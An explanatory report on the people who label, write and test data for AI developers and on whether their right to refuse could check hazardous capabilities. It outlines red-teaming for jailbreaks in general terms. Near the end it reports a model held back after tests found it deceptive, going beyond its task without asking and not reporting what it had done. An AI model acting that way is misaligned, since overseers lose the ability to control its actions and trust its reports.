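# Data Workers and Expert Contractors as a Check on Dangerous AI Capabilities

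## Who trains and tests AI models, and which of their tasks touch hazardous capabilities

AI developers pay large numbers of people to produce, label, rank and check the data used to train and test their models. These data workers tag images, choose the better of two chatbot answers, write exam questions with worked solutions, and try to prompt a model into misbehaving. Most work for or through a data vendor rather than for the developer itself. A data vendor is a company that recruits data workers and sells their output to AI developers.

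A small part of this work relates to hazardous capabilities, meaning model abilities that could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Some workers write the hard biology problems that a model learns from, and some check whether the finished model will give dangerous help to a stranger who asks. In principle, these people could slow hazardous work by declining to do it, or expose it by telling others. One proposal would give them a right to refuse. Its critics doubt that refusals would last or would stop the right things, and some would rather protect workers who report what they see. How well these ideas would work depends a good deal on who the workers are, whom they answer to, and what they make.

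### The workforce and its pay

Nobody publishes a reliable headcount of these workers, partly because developers rarely name their suppliers. Silva traced the supply chain for the Dutch research group SOMO in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, using press reports, union statements and company publications. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 data vendors between them, 18 of which apparently supply Amazon. This is a minimum because it counts only relationships that left some public trace. Crunchbase, a database of companies, lists almost 500 firms that collect or label data for AI.

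Annotators, the data workers who label data or rate model answers, are the lowest paid and usually need no specialist training. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes a Kenyan workforce that often earns a few dollars a day and is so large that nearly everyone the reporter met in Nairobi had done data labelling or content moderation, or knew someone who had. American annotators earn far more by the hour but still not much by the year. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year if the work lasts all year. Two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% got paid for such waiting. The sample is small and a union gathered it, so the percentages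 are rough.

Expert contractors, such as biologists, lawyers or security researchers, work in a different labour market. They write or grade specialist material for models and charge by the task or hour. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) puts the going rate at $100 an hour or more and dates the boom in this work to 2026. That rate is high for the market as a whole. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a commercial job board that collects advertisements from dozens of platforms, listed 4,968 openings on December 5, 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October.

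The best-documented vendor of expert work is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023. In *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million*, two Mercor engineers, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), reported in May that the company was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors. Mercor's website gives a higher, undated figure of $4 million a day, claims a network of more than five million experts, and cites press coverage that puts average pay above $95 an hour. Using the May figures, about $14 million a week split among 30,000 people is about $470 each, or five hours' work at $95. Either the average rate is higher than the typical one or, more likely, most of these experts do this work alongside another job. The network is also more than 150 times the size of the active workforce, though it is unknown how many of the five million would take a given job.

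Developers pay red-teamers to find out whether a model can be made to misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Some red-teamers are contractors. In a July 2026 listing, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, Mercor offered $70 to $84 an hour to applicants with at least five years' experience in a relevant field. Others are on the developer's own staff. In its listing *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI offers a salary of $158,400 to $320,000 plus equity and asks for eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Over a working year of 2,080 hours, that salary comes to between $76 and $154 an hour, so a well-paid contractor can earn about as much in cash as a specialist at the low end of OpenAI's range. Unlike the contractor, the specialist has steady employment and a say in which tests OpenAI runs, and briefs the company's leadership on the results.

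### From developer to worker and back

A developer that wants fifty biologists to grade a model's answers usually contracts with a vendor instead of hiring them itself. Brazeal and Shimozawa describe one vendor, Mercor, as a two-sided marketplace that bills AI labs and other clients for access to experts and pays the experts separately. No contract between Mercor and an AI developer appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the developer pays on top of the worker's rate or whether the contract includes any terms on hazardous material.

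The vendor then advertises the work, sometimes through another company. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes reporting by The Verge and New York Magazine about a woman named Katya, who answered a LinkedIn post from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles promising copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. She ended up doing AI training work through Mercor.

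Workers sign with the vendor. Mercor says its contractors' agreement is with Mercor.io Corporation and consists of four documents. The worker first signs an offer letter, and then gets access to a Worker Agreement with the general terms of work, a confidentiality and inventions agreement, and a tax form. The terms are the same for every contractor, and Mercor will not remove or amend a clause on request. But workers can read each document before signing and decline any of them, and signing the offer letter does not bind them to the rest. An earlier version of the agreement, Mercor's *Terms of service*, barred workers for two years after the engagement ended from taking jobs directly with any client Mercor had introduced them to. The developer is not a party to that agreement, which refers to it only as "the client".

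Contractors then go through a background check, which takes a week or two, and an onboarding session where the project team explains the work. The contract is usually in place by then. Mercor requires contractors to run time-tracking software that takes screenshots. Each week it reviews the logged hours, removes any that look idle or unrelated to the project, and pays contractors on Wednesday. The finished work goes to the client with an invoice.

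Decisions pass down the same chain, with the client's needs determining whether a project runs, pauses or stops. During a pause, Mercor sets everyone's weekly hours to zero. If a project lead removes someone, the support desk cannot reverse the decision. Contractors who want to leave tell their project lead. Turnover is high even among people who want to stay. In an essay that Longreads excerpted, a screenwriter recalls being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

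Silva separates crowdwork platforms such as Mercor, Scale AI and Clickworker, where a large online pool does work by the project or task, from outsourcing firms such as Sama, Appen and TELUS Digital, which employ or contract staff to deliver a service. The difference matters in labour law because employees have protections that contractors lack, but it has less effect on the balance of power between vendor and developer. A single technology company can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, and that company uses several vendors. When Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, Appen lost a client worth about 30% of its revenue and cut at least 100 direct employees. Google also quickly dropped Scale AI in 2025, after Meta announced that it would buy 49% of the company. A month later, Scale AI said it would let go 200 employees and 500 contractors. A vendor that depends this heavily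 on one customer has strong reasons not to tell that customer that some of the staff object to the work.

### Four kinds of work that can touch a hazardous capability

Most data work has nothing to do with mass harm. The work that might be related to it falls into four kinds, each of which gives the developer something different.

Workers supply **training data and graded exercises** to make a model better at something. The simplest form is a good answer for the model to imitate. For a graded exercise, an expert writes a problem with a reference answer or a rubric (a checklist of what a good solution must contain). The model attempts the problem many times, a grader (often another model) scores each attempt against the rubric, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Mercor's undated *Biology Expert* listing, at $30 to $75 an hour, is for writing original questions,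 each with one correct answer, nine plausible but subtly wrong ones, and a step-by-step solution.

The developer gains a more capable model, and almost all of the added capability is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. A model that learns to work out why an experiment failed can help a vaccine laboratory, but it could also help someone who intends harm. The exercises that taught it need not have mentioned a weapon.

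A **dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether a model has a hazardous capability. An expert decides what a malicious person would need help with, turns that into questions or scenarios, and defines in advance what would count as success. The specialist in the OpenAI listing above would do this for biology, considering misuse from planning and procurement through to troubleshooting. OpenAI learns how dangerous a model might be and can then decide what protections to put around it.

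A test like this will understate the danger if the questions are poorly written or the model performs below its ability. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out the most that a model can do. Elicitation can strengthen an ability as well as measure it, so the line between it and training is thin. A set of expert questions with a reliable answer key makes a good test, and a developer could also use it as graded exercises for training.

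**Red-teaming of safeguards.** Developers train models to decline hazardous requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Red-teamers try to get past these protections to find out whether they hold, regardless of what the model knows. Mercor's red-teaming contractors design adversarial prompts, look for "jailbreaks" (ways of phrasing or staging a request so that the model doesn't refuse it) and write up what they find, across subjects that include cyberattacks, biosecurity, fraud and misinformation. OpenAI also runs a "bio bounty", in which outside researchers apply to attempt set challenge questions and can win an award for a successful submission. The developer gets a list of weaknesses to fix before someone hostile finds them.

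**Labelling safeguard data.** Safeguard data consists of examples and labels that teach a model or filter to decline or block hazardous requests. In biology, identifying those requests takes an expert, because an alarming question and a routine one may differ by a detail. A typical advertisement, OpenTrain AI's *Biosecurity & Synthetic Biology Expert (Remote)* (2026), offers $50 to $90 an hour for about 20 hours a week over one to three months. The contractor rates model outputs for biological risk, explains each rating in writing, and does "false-negative analysis", which means looking for risky outputs that a check has passed as safe. Good labels help a developer build a filter that catches more hazardous content and refuses fewer harmless questions from students.

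Withdrawing labour would therefore have quite different effects depending on the kind of work. A biologist who stops writing graded exercises limits what the model learns to do, but refusing to label safeguard data leaves other people less protected.

### Two listings for biologists

A single job can fall into several of these categories. In mid-2026 Mercor posted a job titled *Biology Expert (PhD)*, labeled it "AI Safety", and told applicants that they would help make advanced models safer. Around the same time, it was recruiting for its general pool of biologists through a page that began as a listing titled *Biology PhDs with published papers*.

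| | AI Safety listing | General biology listing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $65 to $70 an hour | $70 to $105 an hour on past projects |
| Who may apply | People with a PhD in a life science, finished or under way, in the United States | People with a graduate degree in a life science and research experience |
| Tasks | Write expert-level prompts; judge answers for accuracy, helpfulness and handling of sensitive content; classify prompts and conversations by set guidelines | Write research problems with reference answers; grade experimental designs that a model wrote; flag textbook answers that would fail at the bench |
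| Biosecurity | Requires sound judgment about biosecurity and dual-use information; welcomes experience with pathogens or red-teaming | No mention |
| Hours | 15 to 25 a week, up to 40 | Vary by project |
| Status | Independent contractor | Independent contractor |

The tasks in the safety listing mostly fit its label. Developers get safeguard data by having people classify conversations according to written guidelines, and they could use the expert prompts for red-teaming or a dangerous-capability evaluation. But a biologist's judgment that one answer is more accurate and helpful than another is also what a developer needs to train a better biology model, and Mercor's description doesn't rule out that use. The same ratings can very likely teach a model both where to stop and how to be more useful up to that point.

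The general listing has no safety label and requires no judgment about biosecurity, but it offers pay for finding where a model's advice would fail in a real laboratory. A model needs this kind of practical knowledge, as well as what is in textbooks, to help with an experiment. Most of that knowledge will be used for ordinary science. Still, a biologist who worried about hazardous capabilities and avoided listings that mention "biosecurity" might turn down the job that builds protections and accept the general one, which makes models more capable.

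There is no sign of a pay premium for sensitive work, since the top rate in the safety listing is the bottom rate in the general one. This is only a loose comparison, because the general range covers many projects and the safety rate covers one. The workers are also not a separate group of biosecurity specialists. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* listing has since closed, and its page now directs applicants to the general network as covering "the same expertise". Another site, OpenTrain AI, carried a nearly identical opening for biology PhDs in July at the same $65 to $70.

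### Refusal, reporting and other objections

Refusal means declining a task or project, alone or with others, because one expects it to cause harm. Reporting means telling a manager, a regulator, an outside body or the public about hazardous work, whether or not one continues to do it. A contractor might skip a batch of prompts and say nothing, which is refusal without reporting, or finish the batch and then write to a regulator, which is reporting without refusal.

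Conscientious objection, which is narrower than refusal, is a recognised exemption from a duty for people whose moral convictions forbid them to carry it out. A conscript needs the exemption because the law otherwise compels service. A Mercor contractor is under much less compulsion. The contractor can turn down an offer, and can end a contract by speaking to the project lead, but has no assurance of keeping the income or getting the next project after saying no. People who speak of a right to refuse for data workers mainly mean this assurance.

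Only a minority of data workers' objections concern a task's effect on the world. Many concern pay, insecurity and unpaid waiting, which have driven most of their union campaigns. Others concern what the work does to the person doing it. Michael Geoffrey Asia, whom Koebler interviewed in Nairobi, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and then worked a second job posing as the voice of AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress and eventually quit. His objection is as serious as any in the industry, but shorter shifts, counselling and better pay would do much to meet it. Those changes would not address the concern of a biologist who thinks that a set of exercises will help a model assist in an attack. A useful test is whether the developer could satisfy the worker by changing the job but not the product; if not, the objection is to the task's effect on the world.

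Some data workers do have such objections, at least as worries. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, 74% of respondents were concerned that AI helps to spread disinformation, 54% about surveillance, and 47% about its use to suppress free speech. About half believed that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. None of these concerns is about a hazardous capability in the sense used here, and all of the respondents had taken the work anyway.

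There is no documented case of annotators or expert contractors refusing a task because it elicited a hazardous capability. Such refusals may never have happened, or they may happen occasionally without becoming public, because contractors join and leave every week, few have to give a reason for leaving, and their confidentiality agreements discourage them from giving one later.

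## The case for giving these workers a right to refuse

Supporters of a right to refuse argue that more contractors would turn down hazardous tasks if they had less to lose by refusing, which would make that work slower and more expensive.

A right to refuse can act as a check on dangerous AI capabilities only if three things are true. Developers must depend on skills that are hard to replace, workers must notice a hazard early enough to act on it, and their withdrawal must hurt the developer in some way. The case also rests on a moral premise, that nobody should have to contribute to grave harm against their conscience. No published work appears to make the whole argument for data workers and hazardous capabilities. Its parts come from writing about engineers, website users, journalists and annotators, and arguments about an engineer earning $400,000 a year may not apply to an annotator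 earning $15 an hour.

### Scarce skill

The fullest statement of the first premise is about engineers and researchers. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) argues that AI researchers and engineers had won several disputes since 2013 because they had a shared culture and scarce skills. One of those disputes led Google to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for drone imagery. People who attend the same few conferences and hold similar views about responsibility can agree on a demand and stick to it. Scarce skills make the demand harder to refuse, because an employer that loses these workers cannot easily replace them or carry on with few staff. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

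As Belfield uses the term, bargaining power is the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Belfield judged that four of the five things that determine it favoured AI workers in 2020. Their employers sold services that needed constant upkeep and depended on public goodwill, the work required rare skills, demand for those skills exceeded supply, and the workers were willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might be harmful, compared with 5% of all tech workers. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers because few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

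Belfield mentions crowdworkers only to note how much less power they have than a researcher with a doctorate. Expert contractors fall in between. They sign confidentiality agreements too, and they work through vendors that sell to a few developers and have little to fear from consumers. Belfield treats high salaries as evidence of scarcity, citing a 2018 report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, or $144 to $240 an hour over a full working year. Mercor's rate of $65 to $105 an hour for biologists suggests that they are much easier to find than AI researchers were. Biologists do have a professional culture, which might help them act together, but high turnover gives contractors few chances to discover that they agree.

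Belfield also doubted that the engineers' advantage would last. Universities were producing more graduates, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less united. The job market has since worsened for engineers for other reasons. According to an organiser quoted by Tech Policy Press, tech workers feel much more precarious than they did five or ten years ago, after rolling layoffs since late 2022 and promises that AI will automate programming. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) also criticise Belfield's theory for relying on a handful of famous campaigns and not explaining convincingly why some succeed and others fail.

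Even if workers have less power than Belfield thought, they might still be worth enlisting if other checks are weak. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that other checks are weak because governments gain power from having strong technology companies, and so have an incentive to rely on those companies instead of restraining them. Reis therefore wants pressure from inside companies to complement regulation, and calls AI workers geopolitical actors because their design choices shape systems that states use. Reis makes the modest practical proposal that researchers and workers jointly design tools to help workers reflect on whose interests their work serves and what resistance is possible.

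Reis explicitly limits "AI workers" to researchers and engineers in corporate and academic labs, leaving out annotators and content moderators. The argument about governments also raises a problem for a right to refuse, because a state reluctant to restrain a developer may be just as reluctant to give the developer's contractors a legal right to stop work. The right might then have to come from contracts, which the developers and vendors write.

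### Seeing the hazard early

Boag and colleagues make the usual argument that employees "can serve as a meaningful check on the company's actions" because they have technical expertise and know what is going on inside. This is plausible for a red-teamer or an expert grader, who may be among the first to see a model give a dangerous answer. Annotators may also know things about the data that their clients do not. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study based on interviews with 52 people who post tasks on digital platforms, suggests that treating data workers as domain experts would improve dataset documentation, but adds that this is not normal practice.

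Data workers are usually told little about what their work is for. Global Voices' *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025) reports on Syrian data workers who labeled satellite images for one project. The client was described as a European firm building autopilots for air transport, not weapons. Its website confirmed this but also listed drones among the technology's applications, including for surveillance. A crowdworker quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review wondered after one task whether the resulting system would be used to find refugees in order to help them or to detain them. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2019), Whittaker told a US congressional committee that even workers inside AI companies often do not know where their technology will end up.

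A right to refuse would be of limited use unless developers or vendors also had to tell workers what a task was for. Even a simpler kind of disclosure, warning crowdworkers that a task could harm their own well-being, remains "ad hoc, under-theorized, and structurally unsupported", according to *Locating Risk* (2025). Warnings about dangerous capabilities would be much harder to write, because a task designer can see that images are upsetting but can't as easily tell whether a set of biology questions will make a model dangerous.

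### What a refusal costs the developer

The most careful thinking about withdrawal concerns the general public, whose clicks, ratings and posts train commercial systems, rather than engineers or annotators. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people have over a company because its technology depends on data they produce. In a data strike, people withhold or delete that data.

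The more examples a model has learned from, the less each new one teaches it, so a company with plenty of data loses little when a few contributors stop. Vincent and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 20% of a system's users could give a competitor around 80% of the best performance it could reach. By the same relationship, a developer that lost four-fifths of its contributors would keep about 80% of its performance. The exact figures will not carry over to expert-written exercises, but the pattern of diminishing returns probably will.

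A strike is more effective when the people who withdraw supply most of the data for one narrow ability. Performance on that ability can then fall even if the rest of the system is unaffected. This is the most promising version of the argument for expert contractors, because a hazardous capability may depend on a narrow body of knowledge that few people can write good problems about. Fifty specialists who all refused the same project might therefore have more effect than five thousand annotators who each skipped a batch.

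Vincent and colleagues also describe "conscious data contribution", in which people improve a rival's technology instead of withholding data from the one they dislike. Small groups can have a large effect this way because they add data where it is scarce. Similarly, a biologist employed as a data worker could decline to write graded exercises and label safeguard data instead, applying the same knowledge to protections. Small groups can have an even larger effect by deliberately supplying bad data, but that is deceptive and possibly illegal, and doing it to a safeguard filter would make the model more dangerous.

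The case for annotators rests more on their numbers and the price of their labour than on rare skill. In 2022, Williams, Miceli and Gebru wrote in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* that corporations know "increased worker power would slow down their march" towards deploying AI systems without studying the harms. They argue that if companies could not get data labelled for a dollar or two an hour, harmful products would be less profitable and would spread more slowly. This could well be true, but it is an imprecise way to control hazardous capabilities, since more expensive labour would also raise the cost of safeguard data. Williams and colleagues also accept that companies often treat low-paid workers as disposable and hesitate to lose highly paid ones. They want engineers to use their job security on behalf of annotators.

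Workers could also bargain collectively over how their data is used afterwards. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that organisations representing large groups of information producers negotiate with AI companies over pay, reporting requirements and limits on downstream uses. The proposal is mainly aimed at journalists, researchers and creative professionals, and it calls for governments to make clear that such joint bargaining does not break antitrust law. An association of biologists could ask for similar terms, such as that a developer not train a model on its members' work until that model's safeguards had passed a test. Each contractor would then not have to judge each task, though the association would need some way to check that the developer complied.

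If workers at only one developer refuse, a competitor may move ahead. Acting together across companies would also address this problem, and some advocates of a union for AI engineers hope it could slow several companies at once. That assumes its members would want to slow them. Engineers who enjoy working on the most advanced systems may be no more cautious than their managers, and if cautious people gather at the companies they consider safest, fewer will be left elsewhere to support a slowdown. It is also unclear whether expert contractors would want one, and no one appears to have surveyed them about it.

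### The moral premise

The claim that nobody should have to contribute to grave harm does not depend on any of these calculations. Boag and colleagues recount that after the 2016 US election, more than 50 IBM engineers who worried that the new administration would build a registry of Muslims published a letter asking the company to let employees "refuse participation in any U.S. contracts that violate constitutional and civil liberties". Staff at Google DeepMind have since demanded a right to refuse as well. Belfield cites resignations including that of Poulson, a former Google employee, who wrote about it in The New York Times under a headline containing the words "I Am a Conscientious Objector".

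A commentary carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Legislators should support whistle-blower protections to prevent limitations on collective action*, asks human rights organisations to press for legal protection for conscientious objectors in technology as well as whistleblowers. It also suggests a legal defence fund, which would most help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

Those people seem the least likely to take such a stand at present. Boag and colleagues examined an archive of 500 collective actions by tech workers, including contractors and gig workers. The archive's compilers had tagged 49.8% of the white-collar actions as concerning ethics, but only 8.6% of the blue-collar ones. The archive draws mostly on English-language news, which may cover ethical protests by engineers more than those by drivers, but reporting alone can't easily explain a nearly sixfold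 difference. The difference fits the idea that people object to a product's effects once they feel reasonably secure about their own pay, and this is the best reason to think a formal right would change behaviour.

But the moral premise only requires an employer to excuse the objector. The employer can then give the task to someone else, much as a conscience clause in medicine lets one doctor step aside while another treats the patient. The objector avoids taking part, but the model ends up just as capable. Anyone who wants refusal to act as a check on hazardous capabilities needs the three empirical premises as well.

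The premise is also easier to apply to some tasks than others. A specialist asked to help a model plan an attack has a clear moral claim to be excused. A biologist who writes one of several thousand dual-use exercises makes a tiny contribution to an uncertain harm, and probably to some good as well. Reasonable people would disagree about whether that justifies an exemption.

### The refusal at DataWorks

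A group of annotators at DataWorks, a small data-services firm inside Georgia Tech, once stopped a project because of what it might do to other people. DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues (2024), who run the firm, describe the case in *When Workers Want to Say No*. The project concerned race and language rather than a hazardous capability, but their account shows in unusual detail how a refusal can work. DataWorks hires adults from communities that are poorly represented in computing and trains them while they clean and label data for clients. It had employed 13 workers by the time of the paper.

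Once a week for about three and a half months, a researcher ran a 90-minute workshop for the workers on how machine learning works and how data can mislead or do harm. In one session they studied two COVID-19 maps that used the same colours for different numbers of cases. In another they drew up questions to ask about any new dataset, and practised on an imaginary app that diagnosed insect bites from photographs.

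A few months later, a computing researcher at another institution brought DataWorks a labelling project. The workers, who were all Black Americans at the time, were to read short statements and mark whether each was in African American Vernacular English. Some statements came from sites such as Twitter and Quora, and an algorithm had generated the rest. The client knew the algorithm was flawed and wanted to measure its errors to improve it. The client had chosen DataWorks over a crowdwork platform because the DataWorks workers would know the dialect.

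They soon objected that there was no single Black vernacular and that they could speak only for a Southern one. They also objected to the many statements that were sexually offensive, homophobic or racist towards Asians. And they began to question the purpose of the project. "Who really wants to be able to identify Black speakers?" one asked. Several concluded that someone could misuse the work to hurt their community. Cleaner data would have dealt with the offensive statements but not the worry about misuse, which concerned the product itself.

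The workers asked to meet the client, and everyone at DataWorks agreed to put the project on hold. At the first meeting, the graduate student leading the project explained that it would demonstrate the failings of current algorithms, but this did not reassure the workers. Several weeks later, the student came back with three changes: a profanity filter, an option to mark a statement as "concerning", and a space for comments. The workers then finished the first batch.

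The second batch arrived several months later and still contained offensive material. Workers who had joined since the first batch could see how the project might harm Black people but not how it might help them. Work stopped again. The project's lead investigator came to answer questions and offered four concessions. She would remove offensive entries under a stricter procedure, let the workers translate statements as well as label them, put a Black student in charge, and sign an agreement, written by the workers, on what the data could and could not be used for. The workers turned down the translation task because they could not represent all Black speakers. The change of student offended one of the new workers, who thought it implied that the complaint was about the researcher's race. The workers completed the project only after the client had cleaned the data and signed the agreement.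 DiSalvo and colleagues estimate that the whole process took about nine months.

The workers did not stop the research, but they got better working conditions and a promise about how the data would be used. DiSalvo and colleagues call the workers' action a "tentative refusal" and admit that the promise is nearly impossible to enforce. The larger change came afterwards, when DataWorks began choosing its managers from the workers, starting with a leader of the resistance, and letting staff turn down projects before they begin. Staff have since declined several other projects on the same dialect.

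DiSalvo and colleagues were studying a workplace they had founded and helped to run, so they had some reason to see the episode as a success. But they are fairly frank that the stoppages forced DataWorks to reschedule other work and threatened its finances, and that the workers knew this. Very few data workers have an employer that would tolerate such stoppages, as a comparison with Mercor shows.

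| Condition | DataWorks | Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary and health insurance; pay continued during the stoppages | Pay for logged hours; a pause sets weekly hours to zero |
| Contact with the client | Workers met the client and questioned the project's purpose | Workers contract with the vendor, under terms that call the developer only "the client" |
| Managers | Invited objections, passed them on and agreed to stop work | The client's needs decide whether a project runs; the support desk cannot reverse a removal |
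| Preparation | Months of workshops on machine learning and its harms | An onboarding session about the task |
| Contact with colleagues | Shared office and weekly staff meetings | A large online pool that works by the project |

A contract could provide some of what is missing. A vendor could promise to pay contractors while it looked into an objection, or to name someone at the developer they could ask about a task. The client's patience would be harder to reproduce. The lead investigator had sought out these particular workers, wanted to treat them well, and could wait months for the labels. A developer preparing a model for release has less time, and a vendor can usually offer the developer other workers.

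### Reaching annotators without their employers

A proposal from 2025 would bypass vendors and developers. It is based on the small choices annotators make all day. Suppose a user says they are writing a novel and asks how a virus might spread through a building. The model produces a cautious answer and a detailed one, and the annotator has to pick the better one. From many thousands of such choices, a model learns how much detail to give when a question touches on something dangerous.

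Most annotators get little training in the ethics of these judgments, so the proposal is to advertise to them on the platforms and forums they already use. The advertisements would link to short guides on the effects of annotators' ratings, and companies that train annotators might also distribute the guides. According to the proposal, this would reach far more people than trying to place AI safety advocates in annotation jobs.

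The proposal lists three difficulties. Verifying that annotators had changed their behaviour would be hard or impossible, companies might resist an outside attempt to influence their workforce, and annotators might see the campaign as ideological interference. For the last two, the proposal suggests presenting the guides as professional advice and stressing a shared responsibility for safe AI.

That would help with tone but not with the annotators' instructions. Annotators usually rate answers under guidelines that the client has approved, and someone who marked down detailed answers against those guidelines could lose the work. The developer might also discard the unusual ratings as errors without learning that they were objections. The campaign could do more good where the guidelines leave room for judgment, or if it encouraged annotators to ask about a task openly. To do that, they would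 need someone to ask and paid time to wait for an answer, as the DataWorks staff had.

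## The case against relying on refusal

Someone can accept that nobody should have to contribute to grave harm and still think refusal is a poor way to control hazardous capabilities. The sceptical case draws on philosophers' arguments about whether one replaceable person's actions matter, reporting on OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to hold back models after testing them, and research on insecure pay in data work. Its three separate arguments are that refusal may change who does the work without stopping it, that it may remove safety tests before it removes capabilities, and that its consequences may fall on the people least able to bear them.

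### Who takes the job instead

Suppose 1,000 biologists in a vendor's network qualify for a project that needs 50, and 200 of the 1,000 would refuse it over worries about misuse if they could do so safely. If nobody can refuse safely and the vendor picks at random, about ten of the 50 will be people who would rather refuse. If everyone has a protected right to refuse, those ten leave, and the vendor keeps replacing people who refuse until people with no objection fill all 50 places. The developer still gets the same exercises, perhaps a little late. The project would be short of staff only if more than 950 of the 1,000 refused.

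Meanwhile, the project has lost the ten people most likely to notice a problem. A grader who worries about misuse might write a stricter rubric, question an odd instruction, or explain in a written rating why an answer that looks routine is dangerous. Someone who leaves can do none of this and no longer sees problems they could report.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar situation in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with small children, objects to chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches them, and points out that it will otherwise go to someone without his scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams objected that this way of thinking cuts people off from their own convictions and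 so attacks their integrity. That may be a good reason for George to refuse, but the laboratory would still hire someone else to do the research.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) observed that most people are reluctant to take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously once they consider particular cases. He also observed that anyone who judges acts mainly or wholly by their consequences will find the excuse very hard to answer.

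In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred baked beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each leaves one villager hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers end up just as hungry, though no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", even a contribution too small to notice counts, so each bandit bears a hundredth of the blame for the whole harm.

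The principle applies where harm builds up gradually, but not where there is an absolute threshold, as in an election, where a few extra votes for a badly beaten candidate change nothing. Data work can involve both. A biologist who writes one of several thousand dual-use exercises is like a bandit taking beans, because the contribution is small but still counts. But a biologist who refuses to join the project described above is more like the voter, because the vendor can still fill the project after the first 950 refusals. So a worker can share responsibility for a harm that their refusal would not prevent.

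One reply is that nobody knows in advance how many replacements the vendor can call on. A specialist who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the post will stay empty has some reason to refuse if the possible harm is large enough, and even a successful search for a replacement delays the vendor. This reply is much stronger for a rare specialist than for a general annotator, and it weakens if models can do part of the work themselves.

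Glover thought that acts of moral independence help reduce social pressure and make people less deferential to the powerful. The workers at DataWorks, who shared an office and argued with their client in person, could influence one another in this way. A contractor who works from home and quietly lets an offer lapse has much less influence, because hardly anyone will know about the refusal.

The excuse that "someone else will" is also easy to abuse. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, raises the worry that people would rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour with specious claims that their actions make no difference. If all 1,000 biologists refused, the project would stop, so each one who uses this excuse is relying on others to use it too.

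AI companies reason about each other in much the same way. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI wrote in its updated safety framework of April 2025 that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But companies do not always act on this reasoning. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down.

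The selection argument also assumes that careful people improve the work by staying, but whether they do depends on the job. An annotator who rates answers under the client's guidelines has little room to be careful in ways the developer would notice. An expert who writes rubrics or designs scenarios for a dangerous-capability evaluation has much more room. The experts whose judgment would be missed most are also among the hardest to replace, so their refusals would do the most both to slow a project and to lower its standards.

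### Losing tests before capabilities

Workers who avoid tasks that look alarming may turn down evaluations and safeguard work, as the two Mercor listings for biologists suggested. Developers could then lose the ability to detect a hazardous capability while continuing to build it.

Some tests are also vulnerable because they depend on very few people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test of whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished experimental results supplied by seven academics. Losing seven contractors would barely affect a vendor the size of Mercor, but if these seven academics had declined, OpenAI would have had to find others with suitable unpublished results or go without the test.

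Losing tests matters because their results can lead a developer to hold back a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI found that it was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond the original request without asking for directions. It also reportedly did not tell people about some of what it had or had not done (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle.

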